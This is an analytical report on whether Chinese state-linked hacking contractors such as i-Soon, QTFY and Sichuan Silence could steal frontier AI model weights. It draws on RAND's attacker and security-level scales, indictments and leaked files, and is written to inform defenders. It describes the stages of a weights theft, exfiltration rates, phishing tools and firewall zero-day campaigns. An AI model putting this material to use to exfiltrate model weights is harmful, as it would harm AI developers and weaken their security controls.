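# Can China's private hacking contractors steal model weights from well-defended AI developers?

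## What would an attacker need in order to steal a frontier model's weights?

Chinese state agencies buy much of their foreign hacking from private companies. These contractors break into networks themselves or supply officials with the tools and access to do it, and many also run legitimate cybersecurity businesses. Their known targets include governments, telephone carriers, universities and defence firms. A newer question is whether they also threaten frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The most valuable thing to steal from these developers is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

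The contractors have three main customers: the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the intelligence service; the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the police; and the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Army units drew most of the attention until the early 2010s, when outside researchers exposed several of them. Malachiński's *The hidden network*, a study for the security firm Orange Cyberdefense, describes how the MSS then took a growing share of the work, partly because hiring contractors had proved efficient. The ministry's provincial offices have far more staff than its centre, and regional and city agencies hire small firms directly, so a single contractor can have many clients. One contractor, i-Soon, had worked with at least 43 separate MSS or MPS bureaus, according to the FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025).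 The police are probably the least likely of the three to want an AI model, because their concerns are mainly domestic.

The companies vary greatly in size. Integrity Technology Group trades on the Shanghai stock exchange, while i-Soon reportedly had 72 employees. In October 2026 the US Department of Justice seized seven internet domains to disrupt hackers working with Integrity, according to The News International's *US launches cybersecurity operation to disrupt China-linked hacking network* (2026). *US Disrupts Chinese State-Sponsored Hacking Tools* (Arghire, 2026) identifies the tools behind the seizure as MicroScan and FishHub, which several Chinese groups had used to scan and break into critical infrastructure. Big firms pass work to small ones, and rivals trade with each other. For example, i-Soon got a flaw in the QQ messaging service from a competitor, according to Malachiński. Some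 "companies" are not true contractors but fronts that MSS or PLA personnel register to hide their own operations, though outsiders often cannot tell the difference.

Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, founded in 2018, is a good example of a small firm in a large web of agencies and contractors. Its hackers call themselves QTFY. In August 2026 the FBI, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and CNMF (a US military cyber unit) reported in *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* that the firm does business with MSS units and larger contractors. They also reported that it employs former PLA members who use their contacts to win contracts and subcontracts, and that it buys and sells exploits and access to victims' networks on a freelance market. In *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, Uren (2026) also lists the PLA as a customer.

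Contractors do some of this work to order and some on speculation. The US Department of Justice describes contractors who hack many targets, see what they have obtained, and then look for a buyer, sometimes outside the Chinese government. Speculation suits cheap thefts, because few small companies could afford to spend a year inside one AI developer's systems in the hope that somebody will pay for the result.

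### What the weights are worth, and why they are not like email

A frontier model's weights are the product of vast computing power, a great deal of data and a lot of accumulated know-how. RAND (2024), the US research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. A thief avoids the cost of training and, according to RAND's report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, needs only two things besides the weights: computers to run the model on, and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024 (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from them. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can run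 the model without its usage restrictions.

A state that stole a rival's best model could use it in its own intelligence or military work, study it for weaknesses, or hand it to domestic companies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2024 report, compares stolen weights with stolen research ideas. Weights give the thief a working model at once, while an idea can improve every later model, but only for someone with the engineers and computers to apply it. A stolen model is worth most in the months before a better one appears, so the thief is under some pressure to be quick.

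The security firm CrowdStrike judged that China-linked hackers were the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the year to June 2026, and that their campaigns fitted Beijing's strategic priorities (Claims Journal, *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says*, 2026). This is evidence of interest in technology in general, but it does not show that anyone has tried to steal model weights.

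Most of what prosecutors have alleged against contractors concerns easier targets than model weights, mainly email. *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, an April 2026 announcement by the US Department of Justice, concerns Xu Zewei, who allegedly worked for the company Shanghai Powerock under the direction of MSS officers in Shanghai. According to the indictment, Xu told an officer on 19 February 2020 that he had broken into the network of a research university in Texas. Three days later the officer told him to open the mailboxes of virologists and immunologists working on COVID-19, and Xu later confirmed that he had their contents. The allegations have not been tested in court, but they illustrate how little more an intruder needs to do to steal email once inside a network.

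Model weights are harder to steal than email. A mail server has to accept traffic from the internet, and one researcher's mailbox is valuable on its own. Weights are stored deeper in the network, and half a set is close to worthless. But the developer cannot keep them entirely offline, because customers expect to use the model at all hours, so copies have to be on machines that are indirectly connected to the internet.

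The attacker would also have to move a very large file. Frontier models already took up terabytes when RAND wrote its report. A connection that carries 100 megabits per second would move a two-terabyte file in about 44 hours. If the developer's limits or the thief's own caution hold the rate to one megabit per second, the same file takes about six months, while a five-gigabyte mailbox takes about eleven hours. This is why some of the experts RAND consulted thought that limits on the rate of outgoing data are among the best protections available. Others argued heatedly that such limits are ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

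### The stages of a theft

Any remote theft of weights has to pass through the same few stages, whatever tools the attacker uses.

The attacker first needs a way in, such as a flaw in an edge device (a firewall, VPN gateway or router that sits between a network and the internet), an employee's stolen password, a compromised supplier or a bribed insider. Such a foothold is often of little use on its own. When RAND had experts score methods of attack, a method counted as a success only if it brought the attacker nearer to the weights, so gaining control of a random company laptop with no useful permissions did not count.

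The attacker then has to widen their access from the foothold by working out how the network is laid out, taking over accounts with more privileges, and moving from machine to machine. The next step, which has no real counterpart in email theft, is to reach the few systems, or impersonate the few people, that the developer allows to handle the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A forgotten, less protected copy of the weights, or an insider who already has permission, would spare the attacker much of this work.

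The last step is exfiltration, moving the data out of the victim's network, which is harder because the file is so large. The attacker must also stay undetected throughout. For capable state groups, dwell time, the period between an intruder's arrival and discovery, can run to years. But every additional action gives defenders another chance to notice the intruder, and one caught halfway through the copying gains very little.

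An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the overall chance of success can be much lower than the chance at any one stage. If an attacker had a 70% chance at each of four independent steps, the chance of getting through all four would be about 24%. That figure is only an illustration, because the real steps are not independent and an attacker who fails may try again. But it shows why skill at breaking in is weak evidence of an ability to steal weights. Much of the published record on contractors is about breaking in. The history of QTFY that the FBI, NSA and CNMF compiled consists mostly of scans and of exploits against internet-facing systems, including several failures. It also includes one large theft, in which the group took data from more than 300 organisations in 2024.

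### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND's 2024 report provides the usual measure for comparing attacks with a developer's defences. It lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods that could help someone steal weights, in nine categories. The list draws on published literature and interviews with 32 experts (the report's conclusion gives 31): government security officials, information security specialists from industry, staff of frontier AI companies, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. Four of the categories are standard hacking: running malicious code, stealing credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, eavesdropping and similar access to networks, physical intrusion, compromise of suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planted job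 candidates. The list even includes armed break-ins and military takeover.

RAND's report looked for evidence that each attack method had been used successfully in the real world. Where there was none, it accepted either the judgement of a majority of the experts who commented that the method was nascent but likely, or testimony from several experts about uses that were never made public. The experts then scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with only basic defences, so a high score does not mean that the method would work against a well-defended developer. Each score also covers a single operation, so the chance of at least one success is higher if many operations of the same class take place.

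The five classes are called operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept them unchanged in 2026. RAND treats the figures as rough upper bounds.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What the operation starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
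| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or the insider's own access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
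| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

OC4 differs from OC3 more in state backing than in money. A successful private company could raise $10 million, but it could not by itself tap a telephone network or give its staff legal cover, both of which RAND includes among the state resources of an OC4 operation. Chinese contractors are hard to classify because they are private firms that already have some of these resources, working from what the US Department of Justice describes as a safe haven. RAND's examples help little, because RAND lists industrial espionage organisations under OC3 and many of the leading state-sponsored groups under OC4, and a contractor could be either or both.

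Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 operation, one at SL4 most OC4 operations, and so on. The levels are cumulative, and RAND attached a list of concrete measures to each:

- SL1 is roughly what a company gets from modern commercial products, sensibly configured.
- SL2 applies good corporate practice everywhere. The weights stay on servers and never on laptops, and outside reviewers test the defences.
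- SL3 assumes that the attacker may already be an insider or hold a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. Authorised staff can touch the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and there are two independent layers of security.
- SL4 isolates the storage of the weights, limits the rate of outgoing data in hardware rather than software, and has four independent layers.
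- SL5 puts the weights, except those in production use, on a network with no connection to the outside, behind eight layers. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

"Hardened" here means SL3 or above, which is well beyond ordinary corporate practice. SL3 is a defence against criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, so a hardened developer could meet all its requirements and still have no good reason to expect to stop an OC4 operation. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, and a company preparing for criminals may never have considered them.

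RAND's experts largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do, but agreed much less about OC4 and OC5. Some thought that SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Side-channel attacks, which read secrets from things like a machine's electromagnetic emissions, and bulk access to zero-days were among the methods they disagreed about most. The top classes are hard to assess partly because of secrecy. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the most heavily resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If this is true, the public record understates what the top classes can do, and readers without a clearance have to take a good deal on trust. The budgets and headcounts in the table are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

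### An operation is not a company

RAND's classes describe operations, not organisations, so whether i-Soon or QTFY counts as OC3 depends on the operation. The same skilled group belongs in OC2 when it sprays attacks at whoever happens to be vulnerable, and in a higher class when it spends months on one target.

A small company can take part in an operation far larger than any it could run alone, because different groups can handle different parts of a theft. One firm can find the flaw, another can sell a foothold in the victim's network, a third can rent out the relay machines that hide where the traffic comes from, and MSS officers can choose the target and do the last part themselves. QTFY's relay network, QTRouter, already works somewhat like this. The FBI, NSA and CNMF found signs that both QTFY's staff and Chinese government personnel in Jiangsu, Qingdao, Jilin and Sichuan used it.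 Separately, a 2025 NSA notice linked three named companies that supply both the MSS and the PLA to a worldwide campaign of intrusions.

China can very probably mount operations at the top of the scale. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Dutch military intelligence concluded in April that China's offensive cyber capabilities had reached parity with those of the United States. But we can infer little about private firms from this, because the best Chinese operators might all be government employees who use contractors for routine tasks, or the state might depend on a few companies for its best work.

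There are three answers worth testing, and they have quite different consequences for a developer.

One view is that contractors add more attacks but not more capable ones. Most of them are mediocre and find only unpatched machines and careless organisations, so a developer at SL3 has little to fear from them beyond nuisance. This view would be supported by a record of contractors mostly exploiting known flaws, attacking poorly defended targets and failing.

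Another possibility is that a few contractors are themselves top-tier, able to find zero-days, move quietly through a well-run network and keep at it for a year. The average quality of the industry would then not matter, because one such firm targeting a developer would be enough to threaten it. Evidence for this would be a named company, rather than a group merely "linked to China", that got deep into a well-defended target without obvious help.

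Or contractors may matter mainly as parts of state-run operations, with the MSS or the PLA supplying whatever the firm lacks, such as exploits, intelligence about the target, a recruited insider or patience. In that case, a contractor's leaked price list or staff complaints would be a poor guide to the danger, and the developer would have to plan for OC4 or above even when the hackers work for a company of a few dozen people.

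## What does the i-Soon leak show about an ordinary contractor?

i-Soon is probably the Chinese hacking contractor that outsiders know best, because somebody gave its files away. In February 2024 an anonymous user posted more than 570 of the company's internal documents, images and chat logs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. BfV's *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), a four-part study of the files by Germany's domestic intelligence service, describes i-Soon as a single medium-sized company in a flourishing industry. That makes it a good test of the view that most contractors are mediocre.

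US prosecutors later provided a second source of evidence when they charged two MPS officers and eight people who had worked for i-Soon. The case became public in March 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* alleges attacks between 2016 and 2023.

### Staff, money and morale

Prosecutors say i-Soon had over 100 employees at times. HarfangLab's *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon's commercial offering* puts the number at roughly 70. Bernsen (2024), in *Same Same, but Different*, found about 130 names in the leaked staff lists, which may include people who had left. Many of these people were not hackers. The Chengdu office did the research and the break-ins, and the subsidiaries in Yunnan and Jiangsu seem to have had mostly sales and support staff.

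In its sales presentation, i-Soon claimed to have more than 70 people in its hacking teams, which consisted of a research team, three "penetration" teams and a support team. But in a March 2022 chat quoted by Bernsen, an i-Soon engineer wrote that only four or five people in the department could carry out intrusions. If each penetration team had about that many capable people, i-Soon had perhaps 12 to 15 competent intruders, but this is a guess because the engineer was describing only one department.

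The company's chief executive, Wu Haibo, claimed revenue of 70 million yuan (about $9.7 million) for 2021 and expected to double it the next year. Prosecutors give a higher figure for 2021, "tens of million dollars", and say that executives hoped for about $75 million by 2025. It is unclear which figure for 2021 is right. If Wu's is, i-Soon's whole staff and annual revenue were close to what RAND allots to a single OC4 operation, 100 people and $10 million for a year. But i-Soon had to serve dozens of government customers at once, and its revenue also had to pay for salespeople.

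i-Soon was often short of money. The security news site Krebs on Security reports that the founders repeatedly discussed flagging sales. Bernsen found signs that they used investment from a much larger security company, Qi Anxin, to pay their departments. Wages were low and stagnant, and BfV adds that the firm had trouble finding qualified people. It ran hacking competitions and a training college with more than 3,000 students a year, partly to find recruits, but rivals poached its staff. Krebs on Security also describes several chats in which employees told their bosses how much they had just lost gambling online at work.

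Complaints about pay are common in any office and are weak evidence about skill. But stealing model weights would probably require the same few experts to work on one target for months, which would be hard for a company that struggles to keep such people.

### The tools

HarfangLab reviewed i-Soon's products one by one and found little that was original. i-Soon's probable flagship, the "Automated Penetration Testing Platform", scans a target for weaknesses and then tries to exploit them. HarfangLab concluded, with medium-to-high confidence, that i-Soon had built it on well-known free security tools. A router that supposedly made its user untraceable probably sent the traffic through Tor, a free anonymity network. Customers were paying for convenience, since a police officer with little training could use i-Soon's menus but might not manage the original tools.

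i-Soon broke into targets mainly by phishing, or tricking people into giving up their passwords or opening malicious files. It sold software that generated a phishing link for an Outlook or Gmail user and copied the mailbox if the victim fell for it. Prosecutors say these products could get past multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), though the Outlook product only sometimes could. The first of i-Soon's written phishing rules was never to send the same email in batches, and others told staff to chat with the target before sending a link. Yet in October 2017 i-Soon allegedly sent phishing emails to more than 100 accounts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the US military's intelligence service, and got nothing. Prosecutors do not date the rules, so i-Soon may have written them after failures like this one.

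i-Soon offered implants for Windows, Linux, macOS, iPhones and Android phones, but it had not made all of them. In one leaked chat, Wu and a senior colleague discuss a customer who wants a Linux implant. The company does not have one, and they consider using a partner's. A screenshot of the Linux product that i-Soon did sell carries the internal name of the control software for Winnti, an implant that US prosecutors had already connected with another contractor, Chengdu 404.

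Recorded Future's *Attributing i-SOON* (2024) describes a more capable firm. The Windows implant was very likely ShadowPad, which at least 13 Chinese groups have used. Recorded Future's analysts think i-Soon was one of the original developers of ScatterBee, a custom packer that disguises ShadowPad so that antivirus programs miss it. If they are right, somebody at i-Soon could do real engineering, and HarfangLab is a little too harsh in describing a company that only repackages other people's work.

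i-Soon's biggest gap was in exploits. It boasted to customers of a "zero-day vulnerability arsenal", but HarfangLab found no exploits in the company's catalogue and only rare mentions of buying them, and concluded that i-Soon could not develop its own. When the founders heard that officials were sharing flaws from the Tianfu Cup hacking contest, they decided to wait until somebody else had turned the proofs of concept into reliable tools. i-Soon got the QQ flaw from a competitor on pay-per-use terms.

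i-Soon did have some ability to find flaws. It was a partner of China's national vulnerability database at the lowest of three levels, which obliged it to submit at least five ordinary, non-critical flaws a year, according to BfV. This is far below what it takes to break into a well-maintained firewall. A company might also keep its best exploits out of its brochures and use them only in its own operations. But the private chats point the same way as the catalogue, and there the founders had no reason to be modest.

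### What customers paid

i-Soon charged the MSS and MPS between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and extra for analysing the contents. The leaked contracts fit this. Bernsen found that a Hubei branch of the PLA and the police in the city of Haikou both required i-Soon to collect the contents of victims' mailboxes regularly. Some of the paperwork was bland. BfV mentions a "Network Technology Service Contract" that i-Soon's own contract book records as the acquisition of various email accounts.

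Other jobs cost similar amounts. i-Soon earned $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry and less for data from other ministries, according to researchers at the security firm SentinelOne cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak*. Access to a private website of Vietnam's traffic police cost $15,000, according to Dark Reading. Customers who preferred to do their own hacking could choose from 22 products priced from 30,000 to 800,000 yuan (roughly €3,500 to €103,000).

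i-Soon's prices don't show what its operations cost, but they limit what it could keep spending on them. Its lowest price for an inbox would cover RAND's budget for an OC2 operation, while its highest would cover less than a tenth of the budget for an OC3 operation. An agency that wanted i-Soon to spend a year inside an AI developer's network would have had to pay far more.

### A long list of victims

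i-Soon got into many organisations with these modest means. HarfangLab's list of victims and possible victims includes ministries in India, Thailand, Malaysia and Mongolia, mobile operators in Kazakhstan and Pakistan, airlines, hospitals and universities. Recorded Future counted victims in at least 22 countries. In the operations that BfV analysed, government bodies made up over 40% of the targets and telephone carriers almost a quarter.

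BfV found that intrusions often lasted a long time and gave i-Soon extensive administrative rights. i-Soon offered customers full control of one Kazakh carrier's internal network, including the file and antivirus servers, as well as live searches of subscribers' call records and a free 820-gigabyte sample.

This sample is about two-fifths the size of a two-terabyte weights file and would take about 18 hours to copy at 100 megabits per second. If i-Soon's sales material is accurate, even an ordinary contractor can take this much data out of a network where nobody is watching the outgoing traffic. So the size of model weights protects a developer only if the developer limits or monitors what leaves its network.

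Recorded Future also linked i-Soon to three hacking groups that analysts had tracked separately and now believe were probably teams inside the company. RedAlpha phished for passwords on a large scale, Poison Carp targeted the phones of Tibetans, and RedHotel broke into whole networks. The Record reported that the FBI also links RedHotel to i-Soon. Recorded Future considers RedHotel one of the most prominent Chinese state-sponsored groups, but it bases this on the group's constant activity and global reach, which reflect how much the group does more than how skilled it is.

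i-Soon did not win all of its trophies itself. According to the indictment, a "close associate" of the company got into the mailboxes of the Taiwanese, Indian and South Korean foreign ministries, and i-Soon's chief operating officer, Chen Cheng, then sold the access or tried to. By the time of the South Korean case he had left the company, and the associate had lost the access and never regained it. i-Soon's staff also admitted to having lost access to some of the data they had taken from government agencies in Myanmar and South Korea, according to Space War.

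### What this says about the victims' defences

The indictment is more useful than the sales material here, because it records failures as well as successes. These are its main US cases:

| Target | When | Alleged result |
|---|---|---|
| New York newspaper opposed to the Communist Party | May 2017 | i-Soon took emails from the chief editor and a vice president |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | October 2017 | Phishing of more than 100 accounts failed |
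| Department of Commerce and its International Trade Administration | May 2018 | A former i-Soon employee phished about 63 accounts and failed |
| US-funded news service for Asia | 2019 and 2022 | i-Soon took emails both times |
| State research university | February to April 2020 | i-Soon got into about 21 user accounts and took data from several systems |
| New York State Assembly | July 2022 | i-Soon tried several email accounts and got into at least one |
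| Large religious organisation | Before 2022, and again in 2022–23 | i-Soon broke into an email server both times and reached about 200 addresses |

The only attacks in the table that failed were those on federal agencies, which were probably the best defended of these targets. The 2018 attack on the International Trade Administration failed partly because the agency used multi-factor authentication, an ordinary commercial precaution that is far short of a hardened network. But the sample is small, and prosecutors can list only the intrusions they know of and are willing to reveal.

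The evidence is weakest for some of the targets that would have been most impressive to breach, including British government bodies. Krebs on Security reported that i-Soon's staff had infiltrated British government systems, and HarfangLab lists about ten British departments and agencies. But BfV treats a leaked list of British bodies as a possible selection of targets, and Recorded Future calls the references to Britain ambiguous. HarfangLab itself warns that it could not always tell whether i-Soon had breached an organisation or only considered it.

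The long list of victims also can't tell us how often i-Soon succeeded, because it leaves out most of the targets that kept the firm out. A firm that can choose among hundreds of ministries, carriers and universities will get into the careless ones. i-Soon did not always choose carefully. In one chat, an employee reports having broken into a university and learns from the boss that it was not on the customer's list. The successes do show that, over about a decade, a great many governments and carriers were vulnerable to an attacker with borrowed tools and a phishing page.

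### Customers with too much data

HarfangLab was surprised by how little of i-Soon's catalogue concerned breaking into systems. Much of what i-Soon sold was software for handling stolen data. One platform took in a victim's emails, made them searchable, mapped who wrote to whom, and used machine learning to sort the messages and pick out information. i-Soon seems to have sold variants of the same program under several names, including one for police investigating online gambling. HarfangLab concluded that i-Soon's customers had no difficulty getting data but struggled to process it all.

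The finding is plausible, because customers would need such software only if they had a lot of unread email. BfV also found independently that i-Soon had trouble selling what it had stolen. For example, it offered customers information about NATO's Secretary General, and they were not interested. But the catalogue's emphasis may also reflect i-Soon's own abilities. The company could write databases but not exploits, so it sold databases, and an agency that wanted exploits would have bought them elsewhere.

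i-Soon's customers had plenty of email, but phishing produces that kind of data, so the glut doesn't suggest that model weights would be easy to get. If an agency did get a complete set of weights, though, it wouldn't need analysts to read them, as i-Soon's customers did with email and found so difficult.

### Where i-Soon belongs on the OC scale

Most of i-Soon's operations belong in OC2, and its best ones in the lower part of OC3.

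The typical job was to phish one person or one office with standard tools, for a fee in the tens of thousands of dollars. A single competent professional could do this in a few weeks, which is almost exactly RAND's description of OC2. But at the Kazakh carrier, the hackers took over the internal network and could look up call records at will, which suggests a team working for longer and with better infrastructure. RAND puts operations like that in OC3.

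i-Soon does not reach OC4 on this evidence, despite its headcount, because it spread its people over many small jobs. Nor does it seem to have had specialists in physical intrusion. It did sell a gadget disguised as a power socket that attacked nearby Wi-Fi networks, but somebody else would have had to plant it. The company was also careless about secrecy. Between 2013 and 2019 domains that it used for hacking were registered in the chief executive's own name, and its staff named victims openly in chats. Outside researchers had been writing about i-Soon before the leak. A thief who has to stay hidden in a developer's network for months could not afford such habits.

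i-Soon had some state support, which RAND treats as a mark of OC4. According to the indictment, an MPS officer gave i-Soon the administrator's username and password for the New York newspaper's website in May 2017, and within four days i-Soon had the editor's emails. A criminal gang could not count on such help. But one password is much less than the vast infrastructure that RAND has in mind, and in the hacking contest episode i-Soon could not use the raw flaws that officials were handing out.

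i-Soon could have got into so many governments without being better than OC2, because a firm that runs hundreds of weak operations will still have some successes. If i-Soon is at OC2, a developer that really met SL3 should be able to stop it when it acts alone. Even SL2 would probably be enough against most of what it did.

### How far to trust the leak

The files are almost certainly genuine. Two employees told the Associated Press that i-Soon and the Chinese police were investigating how the files leaked. Internet addresses in the chats and screenshots match those that researchers had recorded in earlier attacks, including an attack on Tibetans that the Canadian research group Citizen Lab described in 2019. This match is the strongest corroboration because the researchers' records predate the leak. The indictment is less independent because prosecutors could read the leaked files too.

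Genuine documents can still mislead, and i-Soon's sales material exaggerated more than once. It advertised a system for steering public opinion on Twitter that, in HarfangLab's view, could do little more than monitor and hijack selected accounts. The private chats may make things sound worse than they were, as people tend to do when complaining to colleagues. Boasts that the chats contradict, such as the zero-day arsenal, deserve little weight, and the founders' own admissions of weakness deserve more.

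The leak is also partial, and nobody knows who selected the documents. Two China specialists consulted by Krebs on Security suspected a disgruntled employee. HarfangLab's analyst thought a foreign hacking group was more likely, but said this was only an opinion. The leaker could have removed or altered documents, although HarfangLab saw no sign of it. The files almost certainly omit some victims, and if a section on exploits is missing, it would considerably change the picture of i-Soon.

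i-Soon may not be a typical contractor. Most of its customers were provincial or local police departments and provincial state security agencies, according to Space War. Police forces want the emails of dissidents and the records of gambling sites, which don't require much skill to steal, so a firm that depends on police contracts has little reason to develop the skills for harder work. A company that worked mainly for the PLA or the central MSS might be quite different. BfV says that the technical level of the industry as a whole "can only be assumed". Even i-Soon's past targets are an uncertain guide to what it would target next. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at SentinelOne, told Dark Reading that contractors bid for whatever their customers currently want, so their interests could change at any time.

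### Knownsec

A second leak, from the Beijing security company Knownsec, allows a rough check. In November 2025 somebody briefly posted more than 12,000 of the company's internal documents. Knownsec is best known abroad for ZoomEye, a search engine for internet-connected devices. It is much bigger than i-Soon, with over 900 staff and investment from Tencent, according to Chinascope's *Major Leak Exposes Chinese Cyber Contractor’s Global Hacking Operations*.

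Much of what Knownsec sold was similar to i-Soon's products. Resecurity, a security firm, acquired the full set of leaked files. Its report, *Knownsec Data Breach*, describes a system called Un-Mail for stealing email and mapping the victim's contacts, and a Windows implant that supposedly evades more than 40 antivirus programs. Like i-Soon, Knownsec counted the police and the military among its customers. In *Another Chinese security firm has its data leaked*, Cimpanu (2025) relayed another analyst's view that the so-called cyber weapons were ordinary remote-control and data-extraction tools of the sort that police forces everywhere buy. He thought the leak looked "rather benign" compared with i-Soon's.

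The large figures in the Knownsec files are easy to misread. The company kept a library of 24,241 foreign organisations with nearly 379 million internet addresses, but this is a list of possible targets and doesn't show that Knownsec broke into any of them. It also held 3 terabytes of call records from the South Korean carrier LG U Plus. That is more data than i-Soon's Kazakh sample, but Cimpanu lists it among the data Knownsec appears to have collected from badly secured servers, and Resecurity thinks some of the company's other data came from third parties or the dark web. In one document, the writer knows of a published flaw affecting about 100,000 VPN devices but is unsure which of them to attack.

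Knownsec differs most from i-Soon in research. DomainTools' *The Knownsec Leak* (2026) describes an in-house laboratory, 404 Lab, that develops exploits for web browsers, and a separate department that turns the lab's ideas into finished products. DomainTools worked from only 65 documents, several of them product manuals, so its more dramatic claims about the tools' capabilities need the same caution as i-Soon's brochures. But the laboratory also appears under its own name on GitHub, and Resecurity found that most of its members have long records in vulnerability research. A firm like Knownsec would not necessarily have to wait for other people's exploits, as i-Soon's founders did.

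## Which contractors have exploited unknown flaws in firewalls and mail servers?

Two contractors appear to have had working exploits for zero-days, which i-Soon lacked. US prosecutors say that an employee of Sichuan Silence Information Technology, a security company in Chengdu, used a zero-day to break into tens of thousands of firewalls in April 2020. They also say that the head of Shanghai Powerock and a man from another Shanghai company used zero-days against Microsoft's mail server the following winter. No verdict is known in either case, but the technical evidence about Sichuan Silence is unusually good because the maker of the firewalls spent years watching the attackers.

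### Why edge devices attract attackers

An edge device must be reachable from the internet so that authorised users can connect. Office computers usually run security software that looks for suspicious behaviour, but a firewall's owner can seldom install such software on it and rarely inspects its activity. The device also connects to the internal network and often stores passwords. An attacker who takes it over gets past the outer defences without tricking an employee.

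Several China-based groups attacked firewalls made by Sophos, a British security company, for more than five years. Sophos found that the attackers used the firewalls both to get into networks and to stay in them. The firewalls have one web portal where employees download VPN software and another for administrators, and by default neither is reachable from the internet. When people began working from home during the pandemic in 2020, many owners opened both portals to the internet, which helped the attackers.

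Attackers can route traffic through a small business's firewall to hide where an attack comes from, even if the business has nothing worth stealing. Sophos concluded that the mass attacks on its devices between 2020 and 2022 were failed attempts to build networks of such relays for later, more targeted operations. A very high victim count may therefore mean only that the attackers were collecting relays.

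### Sichuan Silence and the April 2020 attack

On 22 April 2020, Sophos received reports of a strange value in a database field visible to firewall administrators. Attackers had used a zero-day to take full control of the devices and install malware, which Sophos named Asnarök. The malware was supposed to remove its traces, but a bug prevented this on some versions of the firewall's software. Without the bug, the attack could have gone unnoticed for longer.

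The next day, Sophos sent out a hotfix, an urgent patch that installs itself. It closed the flaw, removed the malware and made the firewalls send Sophos more technical data about themselves. The attackers had tried to block hotfixes by continually switching off the setting that accepts them, and they changed their method twice during the attack. Dutch police took the attackers' main control server offline two days after Sophos asked for help.

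In December 2024 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging Guan Tianfeng, a researcher at Sichuan Silence, with conspiracy to commit computer fraud and wire fraud. They said about 81,000 Sophos firewalls were infected worldwide. The US Treasury, which sanctioned Guan and the company the same day, counted more than 23,000 in the United States and described Chinese intelligence services as the company's core clients. According to prosecutors, the malware stole data from the firewalls, and after Sophos responded, the attackers altered it to encrypt victims' files if anyone tried to remove it, but the encryption failed. Spies normally prefer to leave unnoticed, so the attackers may have wanted the operation to look like ordinary crime.

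Within days of the attack, Sophos had found its own evidence pointing to the company. A firewall in Chengdu had shown signs of experiments with the exploit since February 2020. Trial licences connected it with other devices registered under the name "gbigmao", which US officials say Guan used. Sophos concluded with medium confidence that Sichuan Silence's Double Helix Research Institute owned the firewall. If so, someone at the company spent about two months testing the exploit rather than simply receiving a finished tool. It is less clear who first noticed the flaw. The day before the attack, a researcher in Chengdu had reported a different serious flaw in the same product to Sophos, though Sophos has low confidence that the two events are connected.

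After taking legal advice, Sophos then took the unusual step for a security company of putting its own implant on firewalls that it believed the exploit developers were using for tests. On 27 July 2020, the implant on gbigmao's devices revealed another zero-day in development. Earlier exploits had needed several noisy steps to gain full control of a firewall, but this one needed a single step and left few traces. Somebody had already used it against a law firm and an IT services company. Sophos fixed the flaw three days later. It knew that the attackers read its support pages, so it included fixes for unrelated minor bugs in the same patch to disguise what it had found.

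The July exploit is stronger evidence of skill than the 81,000 infected firewalls. Three months after Sophos shut down the April attack, gbigmao was working on a better exploit, suited to quiet use on chosen targets. But Sophos did not establish who attacked the law firm and the IT company, and it might have been someone gbigmao had passed the exploit to.

### Five years of improvement, by several groups

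The attackers learned quickly from their failures. The April malware was large and received commands from a central server, so Sophos could study the malware and seize the server. In a second mass attack, which began on 17 June 2020 and used a different zero-day, the attackers left only a small web shell, a script that lets an intruder run commands. The shell required a password, which Sophos could not crack. The infected firewalls received commands from about 175 internet addresses, all belonging to an anonymisation network. This time Sophos took eight days to release its patches.

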